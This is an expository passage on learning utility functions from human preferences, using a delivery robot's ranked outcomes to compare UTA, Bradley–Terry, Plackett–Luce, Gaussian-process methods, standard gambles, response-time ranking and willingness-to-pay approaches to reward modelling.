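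A function with many breakpoints can also fit the ranked states well and other states poorly. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds a complexity penalty that grows with how much the function bends and how many features it uses. In the robot's case, a heavy enough penalty on bending makes every parcel add the same amount and every breakage subtract the same amount, which gives the ratio of 2 to 3 again. The penalty on features changes nothing because the function must use both parcels and breakages to reproduce the ranking. Without breakages, (3,0) and (3,1) would tie, although the owner put (2,0) between them, and without parcels, the three days with nothing broken would tie.

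Sometimes the total error is not zero. Suppose the owner had swapped the bottom two states, putting (2,1) above (1,0). To fit this list, w in the formula p − w·b would have to be both above and below 1. Minimising the errors gives a w of about 1, at which (2,0) ties with (3,1) and (2,1) ties with (1,0). Greco and colleagues list four options: accept the imperfect function, add breakpoints, ask the person to revise the ranking, or look among functions with slightly more error for one whose ranking is close enough. Adding breakpoints would work here, since the new list fits an owner who values the second parcel at 3, the third at 1 and an unbroken vase at 2. The owner may hold those values or may have swapped two lines by mistake, and only the owner can say which, because the fit is perfect in both cases.

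### Features that depend on each other

Even when its value functions are curved, UTA still adds the values, so a parcel is worth the same whatever else happens that day. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives a ranking of meals that cannot be represented this way. The person prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. A sum of separate values would need beef to be worth both more and less than fish.

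One solution is to score some features together. For example, one table gives a number to each combination of main dish and wine, another to each combination of main dish and condiment, and the utility of a meal is the sum of its two entries. This is a generalised additive independence (GAI) decomposition. Larger tables can represent more preferences but need many more numbers. The following figures show how many numbers are needed for 20 yes-or-no features when every table up to a given size is used.

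| Features scored together, at most | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 3 | 9,920 |
| All 20, in one table | 1,048,576 |

Each comparison gives a linear inequality between table entries, so linear programming works here too. The designer doesn't need to know which features belong together, only a limit k on how many can. Bigot and colleagues prove that, for n features, a number of comparisons roughly proportional to 2^k × n^(k+1) is enough to predict most new comparisons correctly, with high probability. This holds if the answers contain no errors, some decomposition within the limit fits them, and the new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones. If no solution exists, either the owner made a mistake or k is too small, and the linear program doesn't show which. Bigot and colleagues suggest starting with k = 1 and increasing it until the fit is good enough.

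A person can also state general rules, which cover many pairs at once. McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, uses rules that hold *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". One example is preferring a programming tutor who got an A in software engineering. This rule ranks two tutors who differ only in that grade, but not two who also differ in whether they have graduated. McGeachie's algorithm turns a set of such rules into a utility function. It works for any finite number of yes-or-no features, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

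The robot's owner might give two rules, that more parcels are better and that fewer breakages are better, other things being equal. With transitivity, these rules settle 48 of the 66 pairs of states, while the list settles 10. But the rules can't settle pairs in which one state has both more parcels and more breakages than the other. The list settles three such pairs, and they are the only comparisons in it that put limits on w. For this owner, two rules and three well-chosen questions would have been more useful than the list.

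### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The methods so far treat errors as something to minimise. The Bradley–Terry model makes them part of the explanation. The probability that the owner chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of their probabilities, and maximum-likelihood estimation picks the utilities that maximize it. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that adding the same number to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one has to fix a zero point, for instance by making the utilities add up to zero.

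The earlier owner compared (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2) ten times per pair, and the majority choices formed a cycle. The maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit predicts the same number of wins for each state as it actually had, namely 13, 9 and 8. With the utility of (3,2) set to zero, the fitted utilities are about 0.69 for (1,0) and 0.14 for (2,1). This order agrees with Kemeny's method and Hodge decomposition, but the individual predictions are poor. The model gives (1,0) a 67% chance of beating (3,2), although it lost six of their ten comparisons. Bradley–Terry allows for random slips around a fixed set of utilities, but no such set can make each state in a cycle more likely than not to beat the next.

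The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the owner picks the best state, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, a state's probability of being picked is proportional to e^u, so the probability of the ranking x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ ... ≻ xₙ is the product, over k, of

e^u(xₖ) / (e^u(xₖ) + e^u(xₖ₊₁) + ... + e^u(xₙ)).

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to rank comparisons by how strong each preference seems. With only two states, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

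Plackett–Luce suits the owner's list better than Bradley–Terry, because fitting Bradley–Terry to the list's ten pairs would treat one list as ten independent answers. But Plackett–Luce assumes that the owner works from the top down. If the owner instead picked out the worst day first and worked upwards, the same utilities would generally give the rankings different probabilities.

### Why a perfect ranking has no best fit

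An error-free ranking has no finite maximum-likelihood solution under either model. If the five states are equally spaced, for example, the likelihood of the owner's list keeps rising as the gap between neighbours grows.

| Gap between neighbours | Bradley–Terry, all ten pairs | Plackett–Luce, whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 97% | 97% |

Larger gaps between the utilities of the ranked states always make the ranking more likely. The likelihood approaches 100% as the gaps grow but never reaches it, so no set of utilities maximizes it. This is true even if the gaps are unequal, since multiplying any utilities that put the states in the ranked order by 10 raises the likelihood.

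Lester Ford found the exact condition for a solution to the Bradley–Terry model in 1957. It uses a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever the owner has chosen x over y at least once. As Han and colleagues state the result, a unique finite solution exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning the arrows lead from any state to any other. In an error-free ranking every arrow points downwards, so no path leads from (2,1) back up to (3,0).

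If the owner had also once chosen (2,1) over (3,0), that one contradictory answer would complete a loop of arrows through all five states and make the solution finite. If the owner had instead contradicted themselves only about (2,0) and (3,1), nothing would have beaten (3,0), and its utility could still grow for ever. The designer can't guarantee a finite solution by asking enough questions, because the condition depends on the answers. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check the condition only once all the results are in.

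The owner's error rate therefore determines the scale of the utilities. If the owner chooses x over y nine times out of ten, the utility gap between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. At 99 times out of 100 the gap is about 4.6, and at ten times out of ten it is infinite.

In practice, designers get finite numbers by adding something the owner didn't supply. One option is to subtract a penalty for large gaps from the log-likelihood. Suppose the owner has made a single comparison, and the penalty is λ/2 times the square of the gap.

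| λ | Fitted gap | Implied chance of the same answer next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

The owner said the same thing in every row. Only the designer's choice of λ changed.

Another option is to stop training early. Gradient descent improves the fit in small steps, and for a single comparison, training ten times as long eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap. A third option is to change the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the counts of wins and losses so that the graph is always strongly connected. The simplest such change adds a fraction of a win to each side of every comparison. Adding a tenth of a win gives a gap of 2.4 for a single answer, while adding a hundredth gives 4.6. Switching to a normal distribution doesn't help, because the estimates fail to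 exist in Thurstone's model too, according to the same paper.

The formula a·p − c·b limits the shape of the utility function but not its scale. Combined with Bradley–Terry, it becomes logistic regression, and doubling both weights still makes the list more likely. Their ratio, w, does converge. When the weights are large, each comparison's gradient shrinks roughly as e^−gap, so the comparisons with the smallest gaps soon contribute nearly all of the gradient. When w is well below 1.5, (2,0) ≻ (3,1) and (1,0) ≻ (2,1) have much smaller gaps than (3,1) ≻ (1,0) and raise w. When w is well above 1.5, (3,1) ≻ (1,0) has the smallest gap and lowers it. As training continues, the weights grow without limit while w approaches 1.5, the maximum-margin answer. Unregularised logistic regression behaves this way whenever some weights fit all the answers. But w converges slowly because the weights grow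 only with the logarithm of the training time, so a run that stops early can end with a noticeably different ratio.

### A distribution over utility functions

All the methods that return a single function hide how many others would have fitted. Gaussian-process preference learning returns a probability distribution over utility functions instead. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe how it works:

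1. Before seeing any answers, treat the utilities of any set of states as draws from a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between each pair of states, usually higher for more similar ones.
2. If the answers contain no errors, discard every utility function that contradicts one of them. What remains of the original distribution, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior.
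3. Draw samples from the posterior to see what the remaining functions have in common and where they differ.

Suppose the designer applies this to the robot's two weights, starting with a and c as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Only pairs with a > 0 and w = c/a between 1 and 2 fit the owner's list. Among those pairs, w is below 1.5 with probability 61%. The probability would have been 50% if the designer had started by treating every w from 0 to 3 as equally likely. The results differ because the list only restricts w to between 1 and 2, so the probabilities within that range depend on the designer's prior.

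In Benavoli and Azzimonti's running example, Alice compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. With their kernel, the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a correlation of about 0.8, while those five degrees apart are almost uncorrelated. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the model cannot predict whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, it predicts with near certainty that she does, although she has never compared the two directly.

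If Alice contradicts herself, step 2 discards everything and the method fails. The usual remedy, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, is to assume that she chooses x over y with probability Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ controls how often she makes mistakes. The posterior is then no longer normal, so one has to approximate it or sample from it. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses the same approach to tune control systems from people's comparisons and numerical measurements.

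People also cannot always tell two states apart. Benavoli and Azzimonti include a model in which Alice reports a preference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold δ, and otherwise reports no noticeable difference. If the robot's owner could not decide between (3,1) and (1,0), w would be within δ of 2 under the formula p − w·b.

A Gaussian process still has the problem of scale, so Benavoli and Azzimonti set the kernel's scale to 1. The method also depends heavily on the kernel, which encodes the designer's idea of which states are alike. If the kernel compares only p and b, the fitted utility cannot reflect whether the robot parked across a fire exit.

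### Few, noisy or plentiful answers

When there are only a few careful answers, as with the robot, linear inequalities are the natural starting point. The designer can see which comparison sets each limit, and the owner can dispute it. Zhou and colleagues observe that decision analysts typically work with little data and expect people to revise their answers once they see the consequences. If the designer needs a single function, maximum margin is a sensible default, as long as nobody mistakes w = 1.5 for something the owner said. A Gaussian process also suits small datasets and shows how much the answers leave undetermined. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) uses one because people stop answering if a system asks them too many questions.

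When people make mistakes, a probabilistic model is usually better. A linear program with error terms can find a compromise between conflicting answers, but it cannot estimate how likely the next answer is to be wrong. Bradley–Terry can estimate this if people answer the same questions several times, and Plackett–Luce can do so from repeated rankings. With only one answer per question and no contradictions, neither model can estimate the error rate from the data alone, so a penalty or prior has to determine it.

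Bradley–Terry is most useful when there are many answers. A standard Gaussian process inverts a matrix with a row for every data point, so doubling the data makes fitting take about eight times as long, though some approximations scale better. Bradley–Terry needs only a running sum over comparisons, and it works just as well when a neural network supplies the utilities, as in RLHF.

The choice of comparisons still matters. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each answer is a wire between two states. The main part of their error bound for the difference between two states' utilities grows with the square root of the resistance between those states. With 20 questions about five states, asking about each of the four neighbouring pairs five times gives a resistance of 0.8 between the top and bottom states. Asking about all ten pairs twice gives 0.2, so if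 the utilities are close together, the error in the difference between the top and bottom utilities should be about half as large.

Han and colleagues also prove that if the designer picks pairs at random, all the estimated differences converge on the true ones as the number of states grows, provided the average number of comparisons per state grows somewhat faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of states. The proof assumes that every pair has a similar chance of selection, that the true utilities stay within a fixed range, and that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers don't follow that model, more data will not correct the resulting error.

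## Finding out how much better one state is than another

The fitting methods reproduce the owner's ranking, but the designer largely determines the gaps between the utilities. Suppose one designer gives the five ranked states utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The robot can either end the day in (2,0) for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of (3,0) and (2,1). With the first designer's utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and the certain option has a utility of 4, so the robot chooses the certain option. With the second designer's utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so the robot takes it. Both sets of utilities fit the owner's ranking, so asking the owner to compare the same five states again would not help choose between them.

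To find out how much better one state is than another, the designer needs more than a ranking. They could offer the owner gambles, count how often the owner chooses one state over another, find out which preferences are stronger than others, or ask what an improvement is worth in money.

### Choices between gambles

A standard gamble compares one state with a lottery between the best and worst states. We give (3,0) a utility of 1 and (2,1) a utility of 0. We then ask the owner to choose between, say, (2,0) for certain and a lottery that yields (3,0) with probability p and (2,1) otherwise, and we change p until the owner doesn't mind which they get. The lottery's expected utility is p, so the utility of (2,0) must be p too. The two designers' numbers imply very different values of p.

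| State | Break-even chance with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Break-even chance with 100, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 75% | 3% |
| (3,1) | 50% | 2% |
| (1,0) | 25% | 1% |

Each answer halves the range of possible break-even chances. Seven questions narrow it to less than one percentage point, so 21 questions are enough for the three states in the middle of the list.

The method rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It requires preferences between lotteries to be complete and transitive, like the earlier preferences between states, and adds two more axioms:

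- Independence: if the owner prefers (2,0) to (3,1), they still prefer a coin toss between (2,0) and some third state to a coin toss between (3,1) and that same third state. The same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order as the person does. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, so it gives the relative sizes of the differences in utility between states, which the owner's list does not.

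Gambles can also express a claim such as "A beats B by as much as C beats D" without using numbers for utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that this claim means the person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. If A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, the probabilities become 1/(1 + α) for A and B, and α/(1 + α) for D and C. For example, the owner in column v considered the drop from (3,0) to (2,0) one-seventh as bad as the drop from (2,0) to (3,1). With α = 1/7, a lottery with a 7/8 chance of (3,0) and a 1/8 chance of (3,1) is as good as (2,0) for certain, which matches the break-even chance of 87.5% from the staircase.

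Bowling and colleagues use such choices to build a reward function for a reinforcement learning agent. Their algorithm sorts the outcomes with a routine called PrefSort, then uses another, PrefScale, to search for the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the person considers as good as each outcome. Each search stops when successive guesses differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Sorting a thousand states takes up to 9,000 questions, and a search that halves the range each time needs roughly 7,000 more for a tolerance of about one percentage point. The published pseudocode instead multiplies its guess by 1/2 or 3/2 at every step, so its guesses can jump around a break-even point of 40% forever, and designers would do better to write this search themselves.

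Questions that use only the best and worst states as reference points can be hard to answer. If the best state has a utility of 100, the owner would have to tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance. Closer reference points make the questions easier. For example, in a lottery between (2,0) and (2,1), the break-even chance for (3,1) is 67% under either set of numbers.

Some people have no break-even point. A different owner might forbid any plan with more than a 10% chance of a breakage and otherwise want as many parcels as possible. This owner prefers (2,0) to the lottery between (3,0) and (2,1) when the chance of (3,0) is below 90%, and prefers the lottery when it is 90% or higher. The switch happens at the same point for (1,0), so the search would give both states a utility of 0.9, even though the owner prefers (2,0). Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints like this can violate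 both independence and continuity.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have also found that people's behaviour departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. This is a reasonable defence of their theorem, but it doesn't help the robot's designer much. A standard gamble derives utilities from the owner's actual choices, so any bias in those choices also biases the utilities.

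Even if an owner satisfies every axiom, their answers depend on both how much they value an outcome and their attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two by representing the task with a reward and the attitude to risk with a utility function of the total reward. Suppose the robot's owner values each parcel at 2 points and each breakage at −3, but judges lotteries by the square root of the points. The five states are then worth 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the break-even chance for (2,0) is 69%. An owner who judged lotteries by the points themselves would give the same answer if they valued (2,0) at 4.45 points instead of 4.

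For a single gamble between these three endings, the designer doesn't need to know which owner this is. The difference between the owners matters once points add up over several days, because the square root then applies to the running total. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a safe €50 and a risky option that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to take the risk if they already have €1,000. Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 people what they would do in a small decision problem with money as the reward, and ten made choices that depended on how much they had already collected.

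Watching someone in a single environment can provably fail to identify their attitude to risk, even when the rewards are known. Two utility functions can both explain everything the person did in one environment but share no optimal behaviour in another. Observing the person in several environments narrows the set of possible utility functions. The robot's designer should therefore vary the gambles and check whether one set of utilities predicts all the answers.

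### How often someone chooses one state over another

The designer can repeat simple comparisons instead of asking about lotteries, and use the owner's inconsistency to estimate the gaps in utility. If the owner chooses (3,0) over (2,0) 73% of the time and (2,0) over (3,1) 95% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between (2,0) and (3,1) is about three times as large as the gap between (3,0) and (2,0).

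The estimated utility gap between two states depends on the assumed distribution of errors. With Bradley–Terry's logistic errors, a 99% preference implies a gap 2.1 times as large as a 90% preference does. With normal errors, the ratio is 1.8. For a 99.9% preference compared with a 90% preference, the ratios are 3.1 and 2.4. Near 100%, the designer would also need thousands of answers to estimate well how often the human prefers one state to the other.

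Knowing the right distribution would still not be enough, because people can be perfectly reliable about trivial preferences. Whitfill and Slocum describe a pair of responses that are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat correcting the spelling and correcting the medical advice as equally important. Real datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so we can't estimate how often people prefer one to the other.

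A strong preference can also look weak if the owner misses an important difference between the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Suppose the owner compares photographs of two finished days that are equally good, except that in one the robot is blocking a fire exit at the edge of the picture. If the owner rarely notices, they will choose each day about half the time, and Bradley–Terry will give the two days nearly equal utilities.

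In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing x over y are

η + β × [u(x) − u(y)],

where β measures attention and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking whichever option appears first. Both can differ from one comparison to the next. The log-odds for the owner's 73% and 95% choices are about 1 and 3. Gaps of 1 and 3 explain them if attention is 1 in both comparisons. Equal gaps of 1 explain them just as well if attention is 1 and 3, and so do gaps of 10 and 1 if attention is 0.1 and 3.

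Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. Without default tendencies, any utilities that rank the majority choice higher in each pair can fit the frequencies perfectly, given suitable levels of attention. If the model allows default tendencies, any utilities at all can fit them. Collecting more answers to the same questions measures the frequencies more precisely but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

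Uneven attention can also make Bradley–Terry put the states in the wrong order. In an example based on Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C. People compare each pair 100 times and choose A over B 60 times, A over C 60 times, and B over C 88 times. The majority is right about every pair, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, it orders the states by total wins, and B has 128 to A's 120. B has more wins because people noticed the difference between B and C much more easily than the larger difference between A and C.

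To look for this pattern in real data, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The main analysis used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. In a Hodge decomposition of the log-odds, the circular part made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it produced 4.2% or more in less than 1% of simulations. The misfit is small, and attention is only one possible cause, because the votes combine many prompts and people. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06).

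Questions about single states could supply some of the missing information. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model in which each response has an average utility r and a spread s, which represents disagreement between people. The probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every r leaves these probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. Fang and colleagues therefore add two anchor labels to each response, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

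For the robot, the thresholds could be 0 for an acceptable day and 1 for an excellent one. Suppose people call (2,0) acceptable 97.7% of the time and excellent 50% of the time. Then r/s = 2 and (r − 1)/s = 0, so r = 1 and s = 0.5. If they call (3,1) acceptable 69% of the time and excellent 31% of the time, then r = 0.5 and s = 1 for that state. People value (3,1) less on average than (2,0) and disagree about it more.

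The two changes that Fang and colleagues prove undetectable are changes of zero point and unit, which are arbitrary in cardinal utility anyway. For a small ranked set, however, the anchors do more than fix the scale, because the choice probabilities can't determine everything else. Three states, for example, have three averages and three spreads. Choosing a zero point and unit leaves four unknowns, but there are only three choice probabilities to determine them.

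Like Bradley–Terry, the method gets the size of the gaps from an assumed error distribution. It outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with many split votes. However, the anchor labels came from other reward models and language models acting as judges, so the experiments don't show how consistently people would apply the thresholds. Anchors also don't solve the attention problem, because an owner who overlooks the blocked fire exit will call the day excellent.

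### Which of two preferences is stronger

People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is large. Xing examined an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried more information about the size, but still only 0.035 bits per judgement.

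People also differ in their usual speed, so two seconds may be slow for one person and fast for another. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed, therefore uses only the order of the response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups in which a faster answer should mean a stronger preference, such as one group for each person.
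2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Put an artificial entry with a strength of 0 at the bottom of each list.
4. Treat each list as a Plackett–Luce ranking of utility differences, and find the utilities that make the lists most likely.

Suppose the robot's owner picks (3,0) over (2,1) in 1.2 seconds and (2,0) over (3,1) in 2.3 seconds. Let d₁ be u(3,0) − u(2,1) and d₂ be u(2,0) − u(3,1). The probability of this list is

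e^d₁/(e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂/(e^d₂ + 1).

The 1s come from the artificial entry, since e⁰ = 1. They make the list unlikely if either difference is negative, so the method learns which state is better as well as which preference is stronger. If the group has only one comparison, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry's. Response times are optional, since any other sign of how strong a preference is can determine the order.

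Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that comparisons of differences can identify utility up to its zero point and unit. Their assumptions roughly require a state halfway between any two others, and five states are too few for that. If the owner considers the drop from (2,0) to (3,1) worse than the drop from (3,0) to (2,0), the break-even chance on the staircase must be above 50%. It could still be above or below 60%, so the comparison doesn't determine whether a robot with a 60% chance of success should climb.

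In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry using 61–83% as much data. It also recovered the sizes of utility differences better, as measured by the Pearson Distance Correlation. But response times did poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of people's preferences between language model responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers, which lengthened the recorded times.

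In the same dataset, annotators had also marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those labels raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement between the four annotators on each comparison raised accuracy by 3 points, and matched Bradley–Terry's result with about 30% fewer pairs.

Agreement has the same weakness as choice frequency, because four annotators would agree about the spelling error as readily as about the medical one. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model prefers the right responses, so the improvement doesn't show that the gaps between its scores are the right size. On MultiPref's own test set, even random strength rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline, so some of the benefit there evidently comes from the training method rather than from information about strength.

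### Trade-offs that comparisons cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people to rate the strength of a preference as a number. Their argument begins with the impossibility theorem. In the theorem's setting, a language model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The data consist of any number of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

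Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better response to a prompt about medicine, and model B gives the better response to one about poetry. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers A, and one who cares more about poetry prefers B. The two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they supply identical data. An algorithm given only this data must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

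The proof depends on keeping every comparison within one prompt. Asking the single ordinal question "Which of these two models do you prefer?" would settle the choice. The standard gamble also uses only ordinal answers, since the owner picks one of two options each time, but enough of these answers give cardinal utilities. Gambles between responses to the same prompt would not help, because the two developers could agree about all of them and still disagree about whether medicine matters more than poetry.

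The owner's list has no such restriction. It ranks (3,1) above (1,0), for instance, so it already includes a tradeoff between parcels and breakages. A list of all twelve states would settle every choice between outcomes that are certain. The robot would face the theorem's problem only if the owner ranked weekday endings and weekend endings separately. The robot could then tell a good weekday from a bad one, but not whether to improve its weekdays at the expense of its weekends.

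The theorem also places no restriction on preferences. If the designer narrows the hypothesis class, ordinal data may be enough. Under the formula p − w·b, w determines how much better any state is than another, and the owner's list already places w between 1 and 2. If the state also included something finer, such as minutes of delay, more comparisons could locate the owner's trade-offs as precisely as the designer liked. But the strength of preference would then come from the formula. An owner whose utility was (p − w·b)³ would give the same answers when outcomes are certain, but would want the robot to take different risks.

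Trade-offs between prompts occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked 100 validation examples. The average error fell during training, but the error rose on 27% of the examples. The data gave no way to tell whether those were the right examples to do worse on.

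### Willingness to pay

To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum ask them the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They then train the reward model by least squares to make the differences between its scores match these amounts.

The robot's owner might pay €4 for (3,0) instead of (2,0), €2 for (2,0) instead of (3,1), and €9 for (3,0) instead of (3,1). These amounts are inconsistent, because the first two should add up to the third but total only €6. Least squares spreads the €3 discrepancy evenly, which gives gaps of €5, €3 and €8. The break-even chance on the staircase is then 3/8, or 37.5%. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the method always selects the most preferred model if it has amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt and people value each extra euro equally.

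The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgements from five people about responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers reported that saying how much better one response was took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better one. One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to the difference between a complete answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message. The value was 0.13 for two accurate answers about the nuclear family, one of which was more formal and informative.

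Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. Some advantage is unsurprising, because only that model had learned from amounts, but the result shows that the amounts contain more than noise and that Bradley–Terry doesn't recover them from choices.

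They also report that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and count this against Bradley–Terry. This is weaker evidence, because the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes how often someone makes each choice in a given pair and doesn't constrain how utility gaps vary from one pair to another.

The most direct test of the method used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the person was indifferent.

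In a larger experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human and supplied exact differences in reward, which real people don't do. Training on these differences led to 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000.

With the human amounts, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
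| Prefers the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts hardly changed how often the model preferred the better response, but more of the pairs it got right were ones that people considered important. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the improvement was 55% in relative terms but only about two percentage points, and both models lost the vast majority of their contests.

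### Is money a good scale?

It's reasonable to assume that the owner values each extra euro equally when the loss is a broken vase, but not when a fire destroys the house. The owner can't offer more money than they have or could borrow, so they may offer the same amount to prevent either of two disasters even if one is far worse. An agent that relied on these amounts would underestimate the difference between disasters, where a mistake would do the most harm.

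Money is also a poor way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, since a rich person can offer more for a slight preference than a poor person can for a strong one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel. Dividing this way amounts to deciding how much each person's preferences should count. The designer of a robot with a single owner doesn't have to make that decision.

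The labellers in this study never paid anything, and many of the answers they priced were to questions other people had asked. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Exaggerating every amount equally does no harm to one person's utility function, because doubling them all only changes the unit. Exaggeration is a problem if the person doubles the amounts for safety but not those for punctuality.

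The amounts an owner would pay can also imply different utilities from their choices between gambles. Using these amounts as utilities for risky decisions assumes that the owner is indifferent between €50 for certain and an even chance of €100 or nothing, but many people would take the €50. If the owner's break-even chance on the staircase is 60% when measured with a gamble but 37.5% when calculated from payments, the designer should normally use the 60%, because the gamble poses the same kind of choice that the robot will face. But a gap that large is worth raising with the owner before the robot faces a staircase where its chance of success is 50%, because the two figures would lead to opposite decisions there.

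## Extending the utility function to states nobody ranked

The robot with the sticking wheel can stay in its dock, (0,0), or go out and end the day in (2,1). The owner's gambles and payments can show how much better one ranked state is than another, but they don't help with this choice because the owner never ranked (0,0). To compare the two states, the learner has to assume something about how the owner's utility changes from one state to the next.

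### What each assumption settles

The owner's list alone determines the order within 10 of the 66 pairs of states. It fixes one of the 5! orders of the five ranked states, so 12!/5! = 3,991,680 strict orders of all 12 states remain possible.

Now suppose that more parcels and fewer breakages are always better, other things being equal. This rule settles 48 pairs by itself. The list adds its three comparisons of parcels against breakages, and transitivity gets one further pair out of each:

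- (2,0) ≻ (3,1) and (3,1) ≻ (3,2), so (2,0) ≻ (3,2).
- (3,1) ≻ (1,0) and (1,0) ≻ (0,0), so (3,1) ≻ (0,0).
- (1,0) ≻ (2,1) and (2,1) ≻ (2,2), so (1,0) ≻ (2,2).

That makes 54. Of the 479,001,600 possible orders, the rule alone leaves 462, the list alone leaves almost four million, and the two together leave 91.

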